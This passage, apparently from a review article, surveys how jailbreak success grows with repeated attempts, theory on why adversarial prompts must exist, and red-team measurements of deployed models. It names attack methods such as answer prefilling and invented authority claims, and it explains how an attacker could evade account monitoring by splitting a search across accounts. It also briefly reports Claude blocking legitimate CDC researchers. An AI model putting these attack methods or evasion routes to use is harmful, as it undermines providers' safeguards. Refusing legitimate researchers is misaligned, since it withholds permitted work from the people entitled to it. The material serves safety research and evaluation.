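The success rate rose far more slowly than the formula for independent attempts would suggest. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 41% after 100 attempts. If every request had the same chance per attempt, that chance would be about 0.53%, and nearly every request would have succeeded by the thousandth attempt. Hughes and colleagues instead fitted a power law,

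−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. The next table compares the two formulas. The power law here is a simple one drawn through the measured rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts, which gives b ≈ 0.28.

| Attempts per request | Equal chance for every request | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 78% |

Hughes and colleagues tested the power law as a forecast by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate after 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable, and for a developer, underestimating vulnerability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

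### Why the average rises slowly

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap using the same data. Each request follows the formula for independent attempts, but requests differ enormously in difficulty, and the hardest ones keep the average success rate down. An invented example with equal numbers of three kinds of request shows the effect. The percentages in the headings are the chances of success per attempt.

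| Attempts | Easy (10%) | Medium (0.1%) | Hard (0.001%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 70% |

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, when the number of attempts is large, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with a very small chance p of success is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The average for Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law, which supports the explanation because every request to it succeeded within the budget, so none were extremely hard.

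A tester who knows how difficulty varies can therefore predict the effect of more attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Their preferred estimate is

failure rate after N attempts = failure rate after n attempts × (n/N)^α

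where α describes how common the hard requests are. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. On GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse than a rival attack on one attempt but better by the fifteenth.

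The shape of the curve at much larger budgets is still in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the curve is not a clean power law because the exponent drifts as attempts increase. In Biroli's model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies, so the failure rate eventually falls faster than a power law predicts. That would fit the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues that were too low. Biroli extrapolated from 100 attempts to 10,000 on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but mostly with attacks that add noise to the input embeddings, which an ordinary user can't do. All these forecasts depend on the requests that rarely or never succeeded during the test, whose success rates the test measures least accurately.

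### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment

A developer faces a related problem when millions of people send different prompts. A test might cover 1,000 queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of queries in which nothing went wrong to predict the worst result in a large set.

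Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a refusal doesn't show how likely the model was to give a harmful answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes the same point about attack success rates, because two models can refuse the same prompt, and so get the same score, while assigning very different probabilities to harmful answers. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a particular behaviour, and examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

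Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest elicitation probability is typically 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. The negative logarithm of the probability, in base 10, falls from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds. Jones and colleagues assume that this quantity follows a power law, so it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase:

| Queries | Negative logarithm | Highest probability |
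|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more. The errors were small in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared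 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

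Risk can also build up across many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.001% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is again about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk for up to 500,000 queries.

The largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, well short of the billions of queries a deployed model receives. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that users don't adapt to the model's replies. It can therefore estimate what many people might come across, but it doesn't account for a determined attacker.

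Measuring a tiny probability by sampling requires many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model and correcting for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer with 10% probability and the original gives it with 0.001% probability, each appearance of that answer counts as 0.0001 of a harmful answer. The estimate is for a given query and could miss harmful answers that the altered model seldom gives.

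### A theorem about prompts that must exist

Forecasts don't settle whether training could remove every successful prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, training can't do this if it only makes a behaviour rarer. The theorem requires more than some probability that a model will show the behaviour, although the abstract presents that as enough.

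It treats the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The proof requires α to be greater than zero and the average score of P₋ to be no higher than some negative number γ after any prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable, which means that the log-likelihood ratio of P₋ to P₊ for the next sentence, averaged over sentences drawn from P₋, must exceed β however long the text already is.

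The proof then works like updating a belief on evidence. A prompt that P₋ is much more likely to write than P₊ is evidence for P₋, so it shifts the model's weight towards that component. Each sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly e^β or more, which eventually overcomes any positive α. For any small ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and the theorem guarantees one with a length in sentences of

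(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α might be 18 to 30 for Llama models and β might be 5 to 20. With log 1/α = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the length is

(20 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 10 ≈ 2.4

so about three sentences would be enough, even though α is only about two in a billion. Making the bad component 1,000 times rarer would add less than one sentence.

Further theorems cover common protections. A protective system prompt raises the guaranteed length roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length, while choosing the best of m replies adds only (log m)/β. An attack spread over a conversation needs more text than one in a single message, because the model's own good replies strengthen P₊. This fits the experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which targets that retained earlier rounds were harder to break.

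Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama-2-13B chat, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. Text from this copy changed the chat model's behaviour within a few sentences, about as the theory predicted. But the behaviours tested were disagreeableness and anti-immigration opinions, which may be easier to bring out than instructions for causing serious harm.

### What the theorem leaves open

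The formula limits the length of a successful prompt, but the theorem doesn't estimate how many queries an attacker with black-box access would need to find one. The proof draws its prompt from P₋, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge is not accessible in real applications. There are so many possible three-sentence prompts that a successful one could exist without anyone ever finding it.

A nonzero probability of harm isn't enough for the theorem to apply, either. Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence with probability one in a million, whatever text comes before it. No prompt can raise that probability, and the theorem doesn't cover the model because it has no persistently bad component for a prompt to bring out. Real models do respond to context. Many-shot attacks, for example, succeed more often as the prompt includes more examples. But whether real models contain a component that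 meets all the conditions for a given harm is an empirical question.

Later theory hasn't settled the question. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) also describes a model as having a safe mode and a harmful one, and assumes that safety training never reduces the weight of the harmful mode to zero. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, proving that a jailbreak is likely to exist unless the model's answers are concentrated in an extremely safe region. The proof assumes an attacker who can find prompts that move the model's output a certain distance towards harm, so it doesn't show how hard such prompts are to find, which is what a red team wants to know.

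The theorem also applies to a model with fixed weights, not to the whole product. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in principle protect a model, and a safeguard classifier can block a harmful answer after the model has written it. Their scores cover only single sentences, while a dangerous set of instructions may need many correct sentences in a row.

### Guarantees for particular prompts and defences

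Some recent methods give guarantees about narrower questions. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. Their program explores the tree of possible answers, starting with the branches that look most likely to become harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so it is never higher than the true probability.

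In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which put the probability of one below 5.2% with 95% confidence. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 0.00004%, so the two limits differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The lower limit proves that the model can give a harmful answer to that prompt, but it can't show that the model is safe. It also holds only for the chosen sampling settings and definition of harm, which in this test was a short list of keywords.

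*Lumos* (2025) extends certification from a fixed prompt to a random choice of jailbreaks. It tested two small models on ten requests, with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks for each. For Qwen3-4B, the certified chance of a safe answer was at least 79% on some requests and at most 21% on three others. These bounds apply to jailbreaks drawn the same way as the sample, so they don't cover new kinds of jailbreak.

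Certificates for defences depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses, has a proof that assumes an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because the success of GCG and PAIR attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The paper's replacement certificate allows a small chance of success, which researchers have to estimate from known attacks. It would not guarantee the same protection against a new attack that survives character changes better than those.

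There are guarantees for attackers as well. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, have a language model write N additions to a harmful request and keep the one that works best. They prove that a measure of the gap between this attack and an optimal one is at most

D / (N − 1)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal attacker and the model that writes the additions. The measure can't be the plain difference in success rates. If only one addition in a million worked, D would be about 14 and the limit after 1,000 attempts would be about 0.014, yet 1,000 random attempts would find that addition only 0.1% of the time. The result describes how an attack improves with more attempts, and a developer can't use it to conclude that a model which survived N attempts is nearly safe.

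## Tests of deployed models and records of misuse

Outside testers have tried to measure how much effort it takes to break particular products, since no theorem gives the answer. They have found enormous differences between companies. There is much less evidence of what people have done with jailbreaks outside these tests.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, expresses the effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four companies' flagship models through the companies' own interfaces. A prompt sent that way usually has to get past the company's filters as well as the model's training.

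The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as ways of framing a request, ways of disguising its text, and fixed follow-up messages. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500.

They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half state a harmful aim openly. Trying everything on four models would have taken

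1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2,160,000

attempts, so the researchers screened the combinations in stages. A combination first had to work on four of eight requests in a subject, then on half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. If it passed the last stage, they counted it as a universal jailbreak for that model and subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the red teamer's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
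|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay. Random search is also an inefficient way to attack. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal in at least one subject, compared with 77% of the red teamer's.

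According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the $58 is enough for an attack that works in every subject tested. The full report supports a weaker claim. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in one subject. Most of those found at random worked in only one, and the red teamer found none for biology on Grok 4.5.

The finding for biology may partly reflect the judge. Three automated graders had to agree on every success, and Timm and colleagues compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of harmful ones. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold:

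0.98 × 0.764 + 0.02 × 0.023 ≈ 0.75

In biology the graders missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would typically have scored 67% and failed. The graders must miss fewer of the most detailed answers, because ten of the red teamer's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the drop from ten to none is weak evidence that the newer model is safer in biology. The counts in the table are probably too low for both weaker models.

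### What it means that two models held

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Since none of the 1,000 random combinations succeeded, the share that work is below about 0.3% by the rule of three. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the result does not rule out a large number of universal jailbreaks made from the same building blocks.

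Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because a separate search for each prompt would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can work particularly well on the most robust models. Their standard is therefore a minimum, and a model that meets it may still be vulnerable to someone who experiments. Failure shows that a model is vulnerable to fixed prompts that other companies already block.

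The researchers tested in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. A separate ranking from August had similar results at the extremes. F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 and Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, the lowest in the ranking. Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28, so on this measure xAI's newer model was much easier to attack as well as more capable.

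### A model that anyone can download

All the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard are closed. Two months earlier, the organisation had tested an open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, through DeepSeek's official interface. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request when asked plainly, but that three simple attacks succeeded almost every time.

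| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak already shared on social media | 100% | 15 minutes |
| An invented claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The post does not give the number of requests or describe the judge, so the differences between the three rates mean little. The most notable result is in the first row, where a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on the new one, even though the new model would have had a perfect score on a test of plain requests.

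The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI used this ability when building its leaderboard, having a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro draft the harmful requests and the sample answers for its grading guides.

DeepSeek later commissioned an outside test of a newer version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found it substantially safer than its predecessor, but adaptive jailbreaks still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails outside the model restored 18.2 to 47.3 points under attack, with the largest gain in biology. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and had no say over the findings.

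An open model is hard to give one safety score because guardrails affect the results so much. Customers of a guarded service get the protected version, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails off. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests each model as a determined attacker would encounter it. It runs closed models through their developers' own services and open models locally, without safety classifiers. Its index, launched on 1 December, combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones and gives more weight to the refusals. Open models are likely to score worse this way than they would behind a well-guarded service.

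### Cisco's conversations

Press coverage can make such tests sound more specific than they were. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* story about conversations in which Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also gives attack success rates of up to 88%.

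The 88% figure matches the highest rate in Cisco's own report of May 2026, by Conley and Chang. That report covers many kinds of content, so the figure is not a success rate for biological weapons. In the report's single-message tests, the models were weakest on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

The report covers 15 closed models. Success rates for single messages ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and for conversations from 7.89% to 88.30%.

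| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Attacks did not always work better in conversations than in single messages. On Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was about 35 percentage points lower in conversations, and the two other Nova models also resisted conversations better. Switching on reasoning, so that the model works through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of conversations on Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 points, a bigger effect than many defences have.

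Reporting the conversational rates to two decimal places overstates their precision. The 6,986 attacks Conley and Chang counted came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation are not independent. They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, so the rates reflect the models' training more than what a customer of ChatGPT or Claude could obtain.

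Cisco sells AI security products, so it gains if customers conclude that models' built-in defenses are inadequate. The report argues that existing benchmarks leave gaps and that Cisco's own classification of attacks helps to fill them. But it also includes results that complicate its argument, such as those for the Nova models.

### How the effort has changed

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute still broke every system it tested.

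Getting past the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers had concentrated on the most dangerous subjects. Open models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, which is consistent with the history of the models that withstood FAR.AI's test. Anthropic had been running safeguard classifiers on its strongest models since May 2025, and OpenAI had introduced layered defences that July.

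Strong safeguards on closed models may mainly delay attackers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones in capability. If an open model can do the same things half a year later and is far easier to jailbreak, an attacker willing to wait doesn't need to get past the closed model's safeguards.

The newest models still give way occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private test items to estimate the chance that one attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. It published these results in November 2026:

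| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks on an earlier OpenAI model. An attack that gets one harmful answer in 70 attempts may not work on the next question, but someone who wants only one answer can keep trying. At 1.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 76% if the attempts were independent and every request equally hard.

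Gray Swan also held a public competition from 16 to 27 November in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. They jailbroke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per message. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. Most people who try for a week or two evidently cannot jailbreak current models, but a minority can do it repeatedly.

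### Watching many requests at once

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that automated attacks can still defeat leading safeguard classifiers. Providers therefore can't rely on judging each message separately, so they also look for patterns across many requests.

Searching for a jailbreak leaves a conspicuous trail. About one in 16 of FAR.AI's random combinations was universal on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who screened each combination on 40 requests, as FAR.AI did in its first stage, would send roughly

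16 × 40 = 640

harmful requests to Grok before finding one that worked, and 2,240 to Gemini. Suppose that a classifier catches only half of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary messages, about the rate Anthropic reported for its latest system. After 640 messages, the attacker has set it off 320 times. An ordinary user who sent as many would most likely never have set it off. A classifier that is too weak to stop the attack can thus still identify the account behind it, and the provider can close the account before the search succeeds.

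Patterns across messages can also reveal an attack when no single message looks harmful, so Timm and colleagues recommend that filters consider the conversation's history. In IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025), the security consultant Joseph Perry suggests training a separate monitoring model to detect such sequences, because he thinks that blocking malicious actions one by one won't work. The same reasoning applies to requests that one person spreads over several conversations.

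Monitoring has gaps. An attacker can divide the search for a working jailbreak among many accounts or companies, so that the records of any one of them contain only part of it. A person who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum skips the search. Nobody monitors a model running on the attacker's own computer.

Account monitoring can also flag legitimate users. According to Constantin, Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A scientist who asks repeated questions about a dangerous virus produces much the same pattern as an attacker, so providers that monitor accounts need a way to recognise legitimate researchers.

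### Recorded misuse

People have used language models to do harm. Timm and colleagues cite news reports about a soldier who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas after using AI to plan the blast, and about a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped mass shooters. They also cite a University of Cambridge study of how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses AI in combat and daily operations, and a 2025 Anthropic report on a cyber-espionage campaign that the company disrupted.

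These cases don't show how often jailbreaks lead to harm. Timm and colleagues list them as misuse in general and do not separate those in which the user had to get past a refusal. Someone planning an attack may ask questions that a model answers for anyone, such as questions about travel or chemistry homework, and better defences against jailbreaks would not prevent that. In most such cases, it is also unclear how much the model added to what the person could have found elsewhere. Nobody knows how many people tried the same thing and failed, so there is no total to compare these few cases with.

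Counts of suspicious questions don't show how many users intended harm or whether any harm occurred. Constantin reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". This is closer to evidence from ordinary use than any red-team exercise, but the count includes people who were curious or worried, and presumably a few who were researching crime fiction.

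Public incident databases can mix tests with misuse. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes how chatbots gave scientists detailed instructions for making and spreading biological weapons. Security experts hired by the AI companies had documented these answers, so the entry records red teaming rather than an attack. Counting entries to find out whether misuse is growing would partly measure how much testing companies do and how much of it the press reports.

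Developers dispute how dangerous such answers are. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, they have responded to similar reports by saying that many of the tests used older models, that newer ones would refuse the most serious prompts, and that the examples do not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Experts quoted in the same coverage found technical errors in one long answer and cautioned that a chatbot alone does not make biological weapons easy to produce. The developers have an interest in this conclusion, but the experts' caution supports part of it. FAR.AI's leaderboard can't resolve the dispute because its graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct.

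The most serious misuse may be the least likely to appear in any record. A developer can report only what it detects on its own service and chooses to publish. Successful attackers have good reason to stay quiet, and developers of open models receive no logs when other people run them. The small number of known cases could therefore mean that misuse has done very little harm, or that it has done considerable harm that nobody has traced to a model.

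### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

Developers can often fix a closed model once they know about a jailbreak. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that in 2025 the organisation found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including those for chemical and biological weapons, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. Before publishing the leaderboard, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report so they could correct errors and improve their defences. The public version omits details that would help an attacker, but governments, safety institutes and established researchers can request them.

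Such cooperation depends more on personal contacts than on established procedure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, although computer security built a disclosure system decades ago. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which has better access to the companies than most people who discover a jailbreak. Without a reporting channel, a researcher may keep quiet or post the jailbreak publicly, neither of which helps the developer.

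In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually keeps it private until the developer has fixed it. This does not work for open models, because no fix can reach the copies already downloaded. FAR.AI's policy is to report a weakness to the developer when the developer can patch it, and to share unpatchable weaknesses with the wider community. Sharing them warns companies that have built products on the model, but it may also alert attackers.

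In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system to help developers that receive many jailbreak reports decide which to deal with first. The system is modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The old social-media prompt that got DeepSeek-V4-Pro to comply with every kind of request would presumably rate as severe on all three measures, while a jailbreak that yields one vague answer after hours of work could be dealt with later.

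A jailbreak may still work after rewording, even if the original prompt has been blocked. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording, and the rewritten versions worked well enough on two of the four flagship models. They advise developers to turn each reported jailbreak into a general template and test later models against many versions of it. They also recommend several independent safeguards, including monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal signals, so that a prompt that gets past one may be stopped by another.

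Large improvements can come quickly. In a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, xAI's Grok 4.7 High scored 93.31, about twice the score of Grok 4.5 in August. Some of the gain may come from reasoning rather than fixes to the model. "High" presumably refers to the model's reasoning setting, and in Cisco's tests of an earlier Grok, reasoning alone made a large difference.
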